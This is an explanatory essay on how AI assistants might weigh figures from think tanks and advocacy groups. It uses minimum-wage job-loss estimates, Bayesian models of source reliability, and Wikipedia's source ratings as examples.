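# How language models should weigh advocacy organizations as sources on contested policy facts

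## Advocacy organizations, contested policy facts and the choice an assistant faces

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, often after searching the web. Many of those questions concern public policy, such as how many jobs a law will eliminate or whether immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public services. The available figures often come from think tanks, campaign groups and trade associations, which do research but also want particular laws to pass or fail. An assistant that finds such a figure can repeat it, adjust it to account for its source, present it alongside a rival's figure, look for a government estimate instead, or test it. There is no settled answer about which of these it should do.

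Suppose a user asks how many jobs the United States would lose if Congress raised the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $25. The assistant searches and finds two research institutes. The Economic Policy Institute's May 2026 report, *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*, proposes setting the minimum at two-thirds of the national median wage and projects that this would be $20 in 2030 and $25 in 2038. It cites decades of research that found "little to no employment loss" from ambitious increases. The other institute estimates that a $25 minimum would eliminate 5.01 million jobs, according to *Democrats' Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable* (O'Neil, 2026), an article in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

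That other institute is the Employment Policies Institute, and both go by EPI. Annenberg Classroom's *Employment Policies Institute*, an entry on a civics-education site, notes that the two have similar names but opposing ideologies. The Economic Policy Institute leans left and sides with labor, while the Employment Policies Institute leans right and nearly all its studies reach conclusions unfavorable to minimum wage increases. Their own descriptions do little to reveal this difference. The Economic Policy Institute's *Describing EPI* calls the organization an "independent, nonprofit think tank", and On Think Tanks' *Employment Policies Institute* says that institute sponsors "nonpartisan research" by university economists.

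The two disagree somewhat less than they seem to. The 5.01 million figure is for the Living Wage for All Act, a bill that would bring large corporate employers to $25 by 2032 and other businesses by 2039, while the proposal from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute reaches $25 only as the median wage grows. Their summaries of the literature are also compatible. The Employment Policies Institute, as O’Neil quotes it, holds that most research over three decades finds that minimum wage increases reduce employment, and the Economic Policy Institute holds that the median estimated effect is small. Both could be right if most studies find a loss but the typical loss is slight. The two models also measure different things, since the Economic Policy Institute's estimates how many workers would get a raise (39.6 million in 2030). The user asked for one number, but only one side answers that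 question with a number, and the other gives a phrase.

### What counts as an advocacy organization

An *advocacy organization* is one that publishes research or figures and also works for a policy outcome. The term covers some very different groups.

McGann (2016), in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, divides American policy institutes into academic, contract and advocacy types, a scheme he developed with the political scientist Kent Weaver. Academic institutes, "universities without students", hire people with strong scholarly credentials, publish books and journal articles, and get most of their money from foundations, companies and individuals. Brookings is the model, but McGann also includes the conservative American Enterprise Institute and Hoover Institution. Contract researchers such as RAND and the Urban Institute write reports for government agencies, which pay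 for the work and largely set the agenda. Advocacy think tanks recruit more from government, parties and interest groups, write short briefs on current bills, and see their task as "winning the war of ideas". McGann's examples are the Heritage Foundation and the Heartland Institute on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left, and he and Weaver add the Economic Policy Institute. Corporations often fund the conservative advocacy groups, and labor unions often fund the liberal ones.

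The definition above excludes contract researchers with no cause of their own but includes university-like institutes when they work for an outcome, as many do. McGann cites Christopher DeMuth's observation that think tanks, unlike universities, do research because they want to change policy.

Campaign groups exist to change or defend laws, and they publish figures as part of that work. Everytown for Gun Safety and the National Rifle Association, for example, do this on opposite sides of the gun debate. Trade associations do the same for an industry. The National Restaurant Association represents restaurant owners, who pay many of the wages that a higher minimum wage would raise.

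### Why the line between research and advocacy is unclear

Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, find no agreed meaning even for "think tank", largely because countries differ so much in history and law. McGann repeats one test from the older literature, that advocacy think tanks do no original research and only put a "spin" on other people's. Neither EPI meets it, since each built its own model to get its headline figure.

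The sociologist Thomas Medvetz thinks this vagueness is the key to think tanks' impact. According to UC San Diego's (2012) summary of his book *Think Tanks in America*, they borrow from universities, government, business and the media without taking on the defined role of any of them. Medvetz (2012) harshly criticizes the results as simplified and sometimes "pseudo-scientific", because the experts have to satisfy sponsors, politicians and journalists as well as follow the evidence. McGann is more forgiving. He thinks a sponsor's money doesn't necessarily distort research, and that quality depends on an institute's culture and working relationships.

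American tax law doesn't separate the two activities either. A body can hold charitable status as an "educational" organization, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, while it argues for a position. The condition in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 86-43* (1986) is a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to reach their own conclusion. The tax agency examines the method and declines to judge the viewpoint. Four things count against an organization:

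- unsupported claims make up a significant portion of its communications;
- it distorts the facts it relies on;
- it makes substantial use of inflammatory language and argues more from strong feeling than from objective evaluation;
- it ignores what its audience already knows about the subject.

An advocacy organization that avoids all four can pass, so the status is poor evidence that an organization doesn't promote a cause. Some also keep a separate organization for political work. The *Economic Policy Institute* entry in InfluenceWatch, a directory run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists a related EPI Policy Center under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying.

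The same finding can also be published under two organizations' names. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that California's $20 fast-food minimum wage reduced employment by about 18,000 jobs. The brief summarizes a working paper by Jeffrey Clemens and co-authors in the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of academic economists. Readers will probably regard the estimate as think-tank output if they find it on Cato's site and as economics if they find it in the working paper.

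### How a source can mislead

*Reliability* is the probability that a source's report tracks the truth. A source can fall short in several ways, and it helps to write a published estimate $r$ as

$$r = \theta + b + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $\varepsilon$ is random error, and $b$ is *slant*, the systematic error in the direction of the organization's cause. Random error pushes some estimates up and others down, so averaging many independent estimates from one organization shrinks it. The same averaging leaves slant where it was.

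*Selective reporting* means publishing only the true results that favor one's cause. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) ran 32 versions of one analysis to estimate the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages. The estimates ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, and Dube published the whole range. An opponent of the law could have published only the negative estimates, and a supporter only the positive ones, without printing a false number.

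Sponsors, including public agencies, can also select which findings are published. McGann describes a 1995 study, sponsored by the US Agency for International Development, of the agency's own programs in South Africa. The researchers concluded that the programs deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress. The agency refused to release the study until they cut that conclusion.

### Disputed facts, disputed definitions and disputed values

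A *contested policy fact* is an empirical question that has an answer in principle, but on which politically opposed parties publish different figures. A fairly clear example is how California's 2024 fast-food wage increase affected employment. In April of that year, the state raised the minimum wage for workers at large chains from $16 to $20 an hour.

The Cato Institute brief estimates that fast-food employment in California had fallen by 2.7 to 3.6 percent by September 2024, depending on the adjustments. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper underlying the brief, estimates a fall of about 3.5 percent after two years. Fortune (2026) reported on a study from the University of California, Berkeley, that found no fall, and the Economic Policy Institute reads the evidence the same way. For the 8 percent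 relative wage increase in the Cato brief, Dube's range implies anything from a 2.3 percent fall to a 2.1 percent rise. Clemens and colleagues and Dube used the same two government data sets, so their dispute is about method, specifically which workers to compare and what trend to assume. These conclusions can't all be right, and better research could in principle show which are.

Disputes over definition or scope look like factual disputes, but more data cannot settle them. The Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024) applied twelve definitions to one set of records for 2014 to 2023. The strictest, which required four deaths in a public place and excluded family killings, gang violence and robbery, gave 99 mass shootings. The loosest, which counted any incident in which a shooter targeted several people, whether or not a bullet hit anyone, gave 10,580. Separate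 databases differ for the same reason. For 2023, the Rockefeller Institute of Government lists 659 incidents in the Gun Violence Archive, which requires four people shot, and 8 in The Violence Project, which requires four killed. Each total is correct under its own definition. The gap between a $25 wage in 2032 and a $25 wage in 2038 is a dispute of this kind that is easy to miss because it is part of a factual one.

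The Economic Policy Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute would still disagree about the bill if they accepted the same job-loss figure, because they also differ on values. The Economic Policy Institute argues that job loss is "not the right test of policy success", since low-wage workers as a group could still earn more over the year even if a higher minimum wage eliminated some jobs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Living Wage for All Act leaves hourly workers behind* objects that a wage floor restricts individual choice, because some people might have chosen lower pay over no work.

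### How a figure reaches an answer

An assistant weighs a source at three points, the first of which is during training. The model processes text in which people cite, praise and attack organizations such as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, and it learns associations with those names. This may produce a *source preference*, a tendency to favor the same information more when it is attributed to one source than to another. Researchers have begun to measure such preferences. The model can also learn a figure without learning which organization it came from.

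Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, describes these systems as a language model joined to a web search engine. If the engine doesn't return an organization's page, the model has to rely on memory or on someone else's account, as when it gets the 5.01 million figure from a news story. Yang examined 366,087 citations from 12 models and compared the mix of news outlets they cited, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most, Google's cited the Indian site Indiatimes most, and Perplexity's cited the BBC most. These numbers don't separate the effect of what the search engine returns from the effect of what the model selects, but two people who put the same question to different companies' models could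 well get their facts from different outlets.

The model then selects what to use from the pages it has and may or may not name the source. *Attribution* means naming, in the answer itself, the organization a figure comes from. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) covered about 14,000 real interactions and found that Perplexity visited around a dozen relevant websites per question but credited only a few, while Gemini gave no citations in 92 percent of its responses. According to the paper, such gaps result from the companies' design choices. Even when a model cites a page, the page may not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research reports with sources. More than 94 percent of the links worked for 12 of the models, but fact-check scores across all 14 ranged from 24 to 77 percent.

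A developer can intervene at any of these points, but a fix at one can fail because of a problem at another. For example, an instruction to cite both sides does little when the search has returned sources from only one side.

### Four policies

*Discounting* means giving a claim less weight, or correcting it, because of who made it. An assistant that discounts would lower the 5.01 million figure and treat "little to no employment loss" with similar caution. *Balancing* means presenting figures from opposed organizations side by side, here with both institutes' full names. Relying on an *official estimate* means preferring a figure from a statistical agency or a publicly funded nonpartisan body, such as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes bills for Congress. *Checking* means tracing a figure to its data and assumptions and testing or recomputing it. Here, an assistant would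 start with how many jobs the model subtracts for each percentage point of wage increase.

Balancing differs from *false balance*, which presents two claims as equally supported when the evidence favors one. An assistant can show both institutes' figures and say that one has better support.

An assistant could also combine these policies. It could lead with a CBO estimate where one exists, put the two institutes' figures next to it, point out that they assume different phase-ins, and then check the outlier. The Employment Policies Institute built its model partly on CBO research, according to O'Neil, so a check might show exactly where its assumptions differ from the official ones. The choice is harder when the policies conflict, for instance when a check supports the organization with the worse record, or when the official estimate is years old and both institutes have newer data.

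## How to update on a claim when the source's reliability is unknown

An assistant needs some idea of how far a figure should move its estimate before it can discount the figure or weigh it against a rival source's. Philosophers call this the problem of testimony. Most of what anyone believes comes from other people's reports, which rarely include a measure of their reliability.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) opens with a reader who sees an acquaintance endorse the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, which the reader doubts. It seems reasonable for the reader to then trust the acquaintance a little less and also to find the claim a little more probable, especially if the acquaintance had seemed dependable. The reader is therefore revising two uncertain estimates in response to one report. An assistant is in the same position when an institute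 reports that a $25 minimum wage would eliminate millions of jobs.

### A source that either knows or guesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out the simplest useful model of this, best known from their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It is Bayesian, meaning that the reader starts with a probability for the claim and revises it according to how much likelier the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The model needs three numbers:

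- $h$, the probability the reader gives the claim before hearing the report;
- $r$, the probability that the source is reliable, in which case it reports the truth;
- $a$, the probability that an unreliable source would make this claim, whatever the truth is.

A reader who knows nothing about how an unreliable source arrives at its claims can reasonably treat them as unconnected to the truth, even though, as Merdes and colleagues admit, no real organization answers at random.

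Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are true, half the sources are reliable, and an unreliable source affirms any claim half the time ($h = r = a = 0.5$). Of the 500 true claims, 250 go to reliable sources, which affirm them all, and 250 go to unreliable sources, which affirm 125. Of the 500 false claims, reliable sources affirm none and unreliable sources affirm 125. Of the 500 affirmed claims, 375 are true, so belief in an affirmed claim should be 0.75. Reliable sources made 250 of the 500 affirmations, so trust in the source stays at 0.50.

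In general, belief after the report is the share of affirmations that are true:

$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,(r+(1-r)a)}{h\,(r+(1-r)a)+(1-h)(1-r)a}$$

The top line counts true claims that the source affirms, either because it is reliable or because it is unreliable and happened to affirm them. The bottom line adds the false claims that an unreliable source affirms. Trust after the report is the share of affirmations that come from reliable sources:

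$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Slant enters through $a$. An unreliable advocate will nearly always make a claim that helps its cause and will hardly ever make one that hurts it. Setting $a$ at 0.95 and 0.05 for those two cases, and keeping $h$ and $r$ at 0.5, gives these results:

| Who makes the claim | $a$ | Belief in the claim (from 0.50) | Trust in the source (from 0.50) |
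|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested source | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| An advocate, when the claim helps its cause | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| An advocate, when the claim hurts its cause | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The discount for slant in the second row is fairly small. Even if an unreliable advocate were certain to make the claim ($a = 1$), belief would be 0.67, because the organization had an even chance of being reliable. The reader's starting trust matters more. If $r$ is 0.2 rather than 0.5, a claim that helps the advocate's cause raises belief only to 0.56. An assistant that dismisses a figure entirely because an interested party produced it is therefore assuming not only that the organization is slanted but that it is almost never reliable.

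### Claims against interest

The third row covers claims that go against the source's own position, which are stronger evidence than claims that support it. If the Economic Policy Institute reported that a $25 minimum wage would eliminate millions of jobs, or the Employment Policies Institute reported that it would eliminate none, the reader should update much more than on the claims these institutes usually make.

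The rule only works if the reader correctly identifies the source's interest, and the two EPIs are easy to confuse. An assistant that mistook the Employment Policies Institute for the labor-aligned Economic Policy Institute would treat a job-loss claim as one made against the source's interest. It would then assign the claim a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.67, and put its trust in the source at 0.91, even though the claim served the source's cause.

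A second weakness is that setting $a = 0.05$ assumes every unreliable advocate errs toward its cause, when some are careless. If half of them are careless, and a careless one makes either claim equally often, then $a$ for the harmful claim is 0.275 and belief rises to 0.82. This is well below 0.95 but still well above the figure for a disinterested source.

People do seem to reason this way. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) ran two experiments with British participants. In the first, 145 people read invented conversations about government policy in an unnamed democracy. One character passed on a source's verdict on a policy, and participants judged how far the other character should believe it. The source might be, for instance, the head of a policy research institute who normally backed the opposition. Verdicts were more persuasive when they went against the source's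 leaning. In the second experiment, 724 people saw two front pages from an invented newspaper. When the paper praised one government policy and attacked the other, its second story was about 11 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale than when it took the same line twice. Their model had predicted about 3 points. These results describe how people weigh sources in fictional politics, where nobody's loyalties are at stake, so they can't show that the weighting is correct.

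Young and de-Wit argue that models which track only reliability cannot produce this effect, because they contain no information about which way a source leans. Their example is a politician who has defended a series of disastrous party policies and must now comment on one that worked. Everyone expects the politician to praise it, and this time the praise will be accurate. A model that encoded only "this politician is usually wrong" would predict criticism. The objection holds against the Bovens and Hartmann model in its default form, with $a$ fixed at 0.5. Letting $a$ depend on whom the claim helps adds the missing information about the source's leaning, which makes the table's second and third rows possible.

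The politician also shows why it is a mistake to discount a distrusted advocate so heavily that its claim counts as evidence for the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants did this, lowering their belief in a claim after an unreliable source made it. But an advocate that makes the claim that helps its cause, whether or not it is true, will be right whenever the truth favors that cause, so its claim may be very weak evidence but isn't evidence for the opposite.

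### Second opinions and copies

If a second, independent advocacy organization makes the same helpful claim, belief in the claim rises from 0.67 to 0.81. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann define two sources as independent when, given whether the claim is true, one source's report doesn't change the probability of any particular report from the other. If the second organization simply repeated the first one's claim, it would have made the same report whether or not the claim was true, so belief stays at 0.67.

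Many search results repeat claims from the same source. The Daily Signal article with the 5.01 million figure and the institute that produced the figure count as one source, as do the Cato brief on California's fast-food wage and the working paper it summarizes. An assistant that found both items in either pair and counted them as two confirmations would be making the same mistake as assigning a claim a probability of 0.81 when it should be 0.67.

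Two organizations might also be partly dependent, sharing a data set or a school of thought without either copying the other. *The impact of partial source dependence on belief and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) covers such cases. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, the formula gives 0.73.

A source may also repeat a claim on the basis of new work. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares a second reading from the same instrument with a reading from a new, independent one. A second reading from the same instrument always adds some support, but it adds almost nothing when an advocate repeats a claim that helps its cause (belief reaches 0.68), since an unreliable advocate would very probably make the claim again. The paper's surprising result is that the same instrument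 can raise belief more than a new one when the reader starts with little trust and an unreliable source would seldom make the claim. With $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.05$, two separate admissions from one distrusted advocate bring belief to 0.99, against 0.97 for one admission each from two such advocates, because the repetition also shows that the first admission was not a fluke.

A longer list of convenient findings can even make a case weaker. Suppose an institute wants to show that a wage law harms the economy, and it reports two separate symptoms, store closures and a jump in prices. Each symptom has a probability of 0.4 if the law is harmful and 0.2 if it isn't. With $h = r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.95$, the first report raises belief in harm from 0.50 to 0.54, and the second lowers it slightly, to 0.53. The second symptom was unlikely whether or not the law is harmful, so the best explanation for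 hearing about both is that this institute would have reported them anyway.

Updating on several reports from one source one at a time, carrying each result forward, gives the wrong answer. After one helpful claim, belief is 0.67 and trust is 0.34. A reader who puts those numbers back into the formula for the advocate's second report gets 0.76, when the correct answer is 0.68. The error comes from ignoring the link that the first report creates between belief and trust, which is that if the source is reliable, the claim it made is true. The correct method treats all the reports together, but Merdes and colleagues point out that it also has a drawback. It starts from the original trust every time, so what the reader has learned about the source has no further effect on belief in the claim. The one-at-a-time method does use what the reader has learned, but it misweighs the evidence and makes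 the answer depend on the order of the reports.

### How a reader learns to distrust whoever is right

So far the reader has had no opinion about the claim. If the reader instead thinks it improbable, with $h = 0.1$, and the advocate makes the claim because it helps its cause, the reader's belief in the claim rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and trust in the advocate falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

Lowering trust in the source is sensible if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the reader now trusts the source less for being right, and that lower trust carries over to other subjects. When the same organization next makes a helpful claim, on a question where the reader has no view, the reader's belief will rise from 0.50 to 0.53, rather than to 0.67 as it would have without the first episode. The dividing line in the formula is $h = a$. Trust rises only if the reader thought the claim more probable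 than the chance that an unreliable source would make it, so an advocate making helpful claims can hardly ever gain trust, and how much it loses depends on what the reader already believed.

Suppose this reader hears from two opposed advocacy organizations that are equally slanted and that the reader initially trusts equally. The first claims heavy job losses and the second denies them. The two claims cancel, so the reader's belief in heavy losses stays at 0.10, but trust in the first organization falls to 0.05 while trust in the second ends at 0.46. A reader who began with a belief of 0.90 would end with trust of 0.46 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Neither reader has learned anything about jobs, but they now disagree about which organization to believe next time. An assistant's starting belief comes from its training text, so if that text leans toward one side of a dispute, updating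 this way will lead the assistant to trust that side's organizations more.

Merdes and colleagues tested whether a steady supply of real evidence would correct the mistake, using simulated readers who received ten reports from a single source. Some readers revised their trust after each report according to how well it fitted their current belief. Others assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. The first group was hardly more accurate than the second. None of the readers could recognize a consistently wrong source, even those using a rival model that the philosopher Erik Olsson designed to allow for that possibility. Such a source's reports agree with each other, which looks like confirmation to the reader.

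The readers judged sources better when the researchers first told them the true frequency of correct claims, especially when it was very high or very low. Their beliefs about the claims improved less. At those extremes, they almost ignored the reports, and some did worse with a highly reliable source than they would have done without knowing the frequency. The abstract of *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* calls recent results for Olsson's model "disastrous", which seems a fair judgment of using agreement as the only guide.

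Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated communities of 30, 60 and 90 members trying to settle one true-or-false question over 50 rounds, with evidence that was right 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time. They counted a community as polarized if at least one member ended more than 99.9 percent sure that the claim was true and at least one more than 99.9 percent sure that it was false. Without conversation, communities never polarized when members gave all sources the same fixed trust, but some did when members judged evidence by whether it agreed with them. Conversation increased polarization in both cases. It had a larger effect than judging sources by agreement, and the two effects could compound each other. Either one was enough to polarize a community, even though the simulated members had no feelings or party loyalties and aimed only to be right.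 The method of judging sources again made surprisingly little difference to accuracy.

### Interpretive blindness

A reader who relies on a few sources risks the opposite error of trusting them too much. In *Interpretive Blindness*, Asher and Hunter (2021) describe a learner whose only information about a subject comes from one body of testimony. The learner starts with a probability of 0.6 that the testimony is trustworthy and 0.4 that it isn't. Each new installment is four times as probable if the testimony is trustworthy as if it isn't, so three updates raise the learner's confidence in the source to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99, even though the learner has checked nothing against the world. The learner then gives almost no weight to evidence from anywhere else, because it would be credible only on hypotheses that now seem very improbable.

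Asher and Hunter add that repeating old content can drive the process. This happens only if the learner counts a repeat as new evidence, which is the copying error again, so a learner who avoids that error won't be misled by repetition. New installments that are merely consistent with the old ones are harder to deal with, because a trustworthy source would also be consistent.

Asher and Hunter think that judging sources by a higher standard, such as their consistency, their record of prediction or their agreement with others, can also fail. They call testimony *argumentatively complete* when it offers an answer to every challenge, including challenges to its own credibility, and attacks the standards a critic might apply. A campaign group with this kind of testimony would dismiss official statistics by saying that the statisticians are captured, and academic economists by pointing to who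 funds them. Asher and Hunter say that Newsmax and One America News come close to this, and they see a milder claim to completeness in the *New York Times* slogan about "all the news that's fit to print".

They prove that nobody can argue such a learner out of its position, but the proof assumes that the learner accepts a new way of evaluating sources only if there is no argument against it. They identify this assumption as the proof's weak point. A sensible learner needn't follow that rule, because some arguments against a new method are bad, and a source that has a rebuttal ready for every possible critic deserves suspicion for that reason alone. Unlike this learner, an assistant can also search more widely, although that helps only if the search returns something from outside the circle.

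### Settled questions and outside records

The main reply is to stop using the disputed claim to judge the source. Hahn and colleagues contrast belief-based trust with *outcome-based* estimation, which is how a manufacturer evaluates a pregnancy test. The manufacturer gives the test to many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts hits and false alarms. The reader's opinions play no part in such an estimate. But many claims concern things that happen only once. The United States has never had a $25 federal minimum wage, for example, so there are no past cases against which to check a source's predictions about one.

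An organization that makes one untestable claim has usually made others that have since been confirmed or refuted. Bovens and Hartmann describe an archaeologist who tests a doubtful dating technique on artifacts with dates chiseled into them. If the technique gets those dates right, its results for an undated artifact deserve more confidence. For an advocacy organization, the equivalent test might be to compare its past forecasts with later official counts.

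Under this model, the settled questions most worth looking up are those where the truth hurt the organization's cause. If trust again starts at $r = 0.5$, one accurate report of a truth that suited the organization raises it only to 0.51, since an unreliable advocate would very likely have made the same claim. Ten such reports raise it to 0.63. One accurate report of a truth that hurt the cause raises it to 0.95, and the organization's next claim that favors its cause then raises belief in that claim from 0.50 to 0.96. A simple percentage of correct claims is therefore a poor measure of reliability, because an institute that opposes every tax could score well over a period in which taxes happened to do badly.

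In the strict model, a single false report reduces trust to zero because a reliable source never errs. That is too harsh for real research, and a usable version would allow for honest mistakes. It is harder to find settled questions that resemble the open one closely enough for the record to carry over, and that are properly settled. Economists disagree about the employment effect of California's $20 fast-food wage, for example, so it can't be used to test what various institutes predicted. Bovens and Hartmann also consider an archaeologist who has no chiseled dates and compares one doubtful technique with another. They find that agreement can lower confidence when the second technique is probably unreliable and the agreed results are implausible. Two allied think tanks that vouch for each other's surprising numbers are in roughly this position.

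When a source has no usable record, the simulations suggest that the assistant should keep its trust in that source fixed. Fixed trust did about as well as trust revised by agreement, and it didn't cause polarization on its own. An assistant can adjust its estimate modestly in response to a surprising figure from the Heritage Foundation or the Center for American Progress, and wait for an independent result before concluding anything about the organization. It also doesn't need an exact value for $r$. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) identified conditions under which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs. As their later paper restates them, the reader must be right about which way each piece of evidence points, and the pieces must be independent. With enough such evidence, errors in the weights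 stop mattering. Independence is the harder condition to meet here, because advocacy figures often share authors, data or a press release.

### Numbers and selection

The model applies to claims that are either true or false, but the user in the minimum wage example asked for a number. The figure of 5.01 million is almost certainly not exactly right, and the size and direction of the error matter. The figure can be turned into a yes-or-no claim, such as "more than a million jobs", but the result then depends on the threshold chosen. An unreliable opponent of the law would affirm "some jobs" more readily than "five million jobs", so each version needs its own $a$. Pooling numerical estimates requires a model of the size of each source's error, including the slant term $b$, which the model here doesn't have.

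The formula also doesn't account for deliberate selection. It assumes that an unreliable source makes claims without regard to the truth, whereas an organization that reports selectively makes only true ones. Such an organization would be right about every settled question it chose to address, so the reader would assign it a high $r$. Under the formula, the reader would then believe nearly everything it published, with no allowance for what it had left out.

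## The case for discounting organizations by record or ideology

A user who asks for a number needs to know how far a source's figure is likely to be off, and in which direction. Supporters of discounting think an assistant can often estimate both from what it knows about the organization. They argue that sources with a stake in an issue err in a predictable direction and that nobody can check every figure, so an assistant should use a source's identity as evidence about its errors.

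### The argument

Interested sources can err in a predictable direction without anyone lying. Researchers at an institute that opposes minimum wages will probably look harder for mistakes in a study that finds no job losses than in one that finds many. Researchers at a labor-aligned institute will probably do the reverse. So if the Employment Policies Institute's figure of 5.01 million lost jobs is wrong, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

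Checking an advocacy organization's figure properly takes time, and a single question can turn up a dozen such figures. AI agents can now do much of this work when an organization publishes its data and code, which makes time less of an obstacle.

A hypothetical example illustrates the value of knowing the source. Suppose an assistant's other evidence points to a loss of 1 million jobs, with a standard deviation of 1 million, and an institute reports a loss of 5 million. If the institute's random error also has a standard deviation of 1 million and the assistant assumes no slant, it should weight the two equally and estimate a loss of 3 million.

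Now suppose the institute's past figures on similar questions ran 1.5 million too high on average, and that this slant varied from one figure to the next with a standard deviation of 1 million. The assistant should first subtract 1.5 million, which leaves 3.5 million. It should also give the corrected figure less weight, because slant has added to the uncertainty:

$$w = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2+\tau^2} = \frac{1}{1+1+1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

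Here $v$ is the variance of the assistant's own estimate, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the random error, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the slant. The new estimate is $1 + \frac{1}{3}(3.5 - 1)$, or about 1.8 million.

So a discount can involve both a correction and a lower weight. A correction is risky when the assistant is only guessing at the size of the slant. If the assistant had subtracted 4 million, its estimate would have stayed at 1 million, as if the institute had published nothing.

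### Record, funding and ideology

An organization's track record is the only one of the usual grounds for discounting it that can show how large its slant is as well as the direction. But many organizations lack a usable track record.

An organization's ideology suggests the direction of any bias but gives little indication of its size, and a left-right label can even get the direction wrong. The Cato Institute is usually placed on the right, but it is libertarian and favors more immigration. An assistant that knew only the label might assume that Cato overstates what immigrants cost the government, when any bias would probably run the other way. The assistant needs to know the organization's position on the specific question, both to judge the direction of bias and to recognize a claim against interest, which counts as unusually strong evidence under the testimony formula.

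Funding is informative when the funder has a stake in the answer, as restaurant owners and labor unions both do in the minimum wage. But sponsors often choose organizations that already agree with them, so the money may be a sign of slant without having caused it. General grants are even less informative. *American Enterprise Institute*, a page by the media-rating company AllSides, reports that the donor fund DonorsTrust gave the conservative think tank (AEI) $1,954,280 in 2024 for general operations and several projects. An assistant can infer almost nothing from such a grant about whether a particular AEI estimate is too high.

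The argument therefore supports discounting an organization by its record, and using ideology and funding as rough substitutes only when it has no record. Any effect that donors and politics had on an institute's past wage forecasts is already included in the errors of those forecasts, so deducting again for each would count the same slant three times.

### Is this an ad hominem fallacy?

Critics of discounting object that a claim is true or false regardless of who makes it, so rejecting a figure because Heritage or the Center for American Progress published it is an ad hominem fallacy. They're right when the organization has offered an argument anyone can inspect. If an institute publishes its data and code and the calculation runs, its donors don't affect whether the arithmetic is correct.

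But a figure usually comes with much less than that, so readers have to take part of it on trust. Even an open calculation involves a choice of method, as Dube's 32 versions of one analysis showed, and readers have to trust that the organization chose fairly. Because they are relying partly on the organization's testimony, its reliability is relevant.

The assistant should therefore discount an organization's figure only for what it hasn't checked, and discount it less as it checks more. It is a fallacy to keep discounting a figure that has passed a thorough check, or to treat an organization's slant as proof that its figure is false.

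### How Wikipedia's editors rate sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have kept a public list of source ratings, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, since 2018. Editors debate disputed sources on a noticeboard and may open a *request for comment*, a formal discussion that ends with someone writing up the consensus. The list summarizes the results for sources that keep coming up. A source needs two significant discussions or one request for comment to be listed, and its absence is not evidence about its quality.

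Editors rate a source as generally reliable, generally unreliable, or "no consensus", which falls between the two. They can also *deprecate* a source, which rules it out for nearly everything except uncontroversial facts about itself, or *blacklist* it, which blocks links to its site.

Editors can also ask for attribution, so that an article says "according to the Cato Institute" instead of stating the claim as fact. In a May 2021 debate about think tanks on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, one editor said that attribution with a link "normally clears up the problem". The link matters because a reader who has never heard of the Cato Institute can't tell from the name alone whether to discount its figure. The same editor advised looking closely at any think tank that has no Wikipedia article.

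The table gives the rulings as of June 2025, except for Heritage's, which is as of autumn 2026.

| Organization | Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | All | Deprecated and blacklisted |
| Anti-Defamation League (ADL) | Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including related antisemitism | Generally unreliable |
| ADL | Other antisemitism | No consensus; judge case by case and attribute labels |
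| ADL | Everything else, including US hate groups | Generally reliable; attribute labels |
| Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) | US hate groups and extremism | Generally reliable; attribute its views |
| Cato Institute | Anything beyond its own opinion | No consensus; attribute |
| Center for Economic and Policy Research | All | No consensus; attribute |
| Amnesty International | Facts | Generally reliable |

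Wikipedia editors have given the ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, three ratings because they judged its reliability by topic. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* recounts that an earlier request for comment had found it generally reliable, with a note that some editors advised caution on Israel and Palestine. In 2024 an editor on the reliable sources noticeboard split the question by topic, and about 120 editors debated it over two months. For the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the entry in the perennial sources list cites false and misleading statements that the ADL never retracted and its role as a pro-Israeli advocacy group, so the ruling rests on both record and ideology. The ADL called the downgrade part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized the decision.

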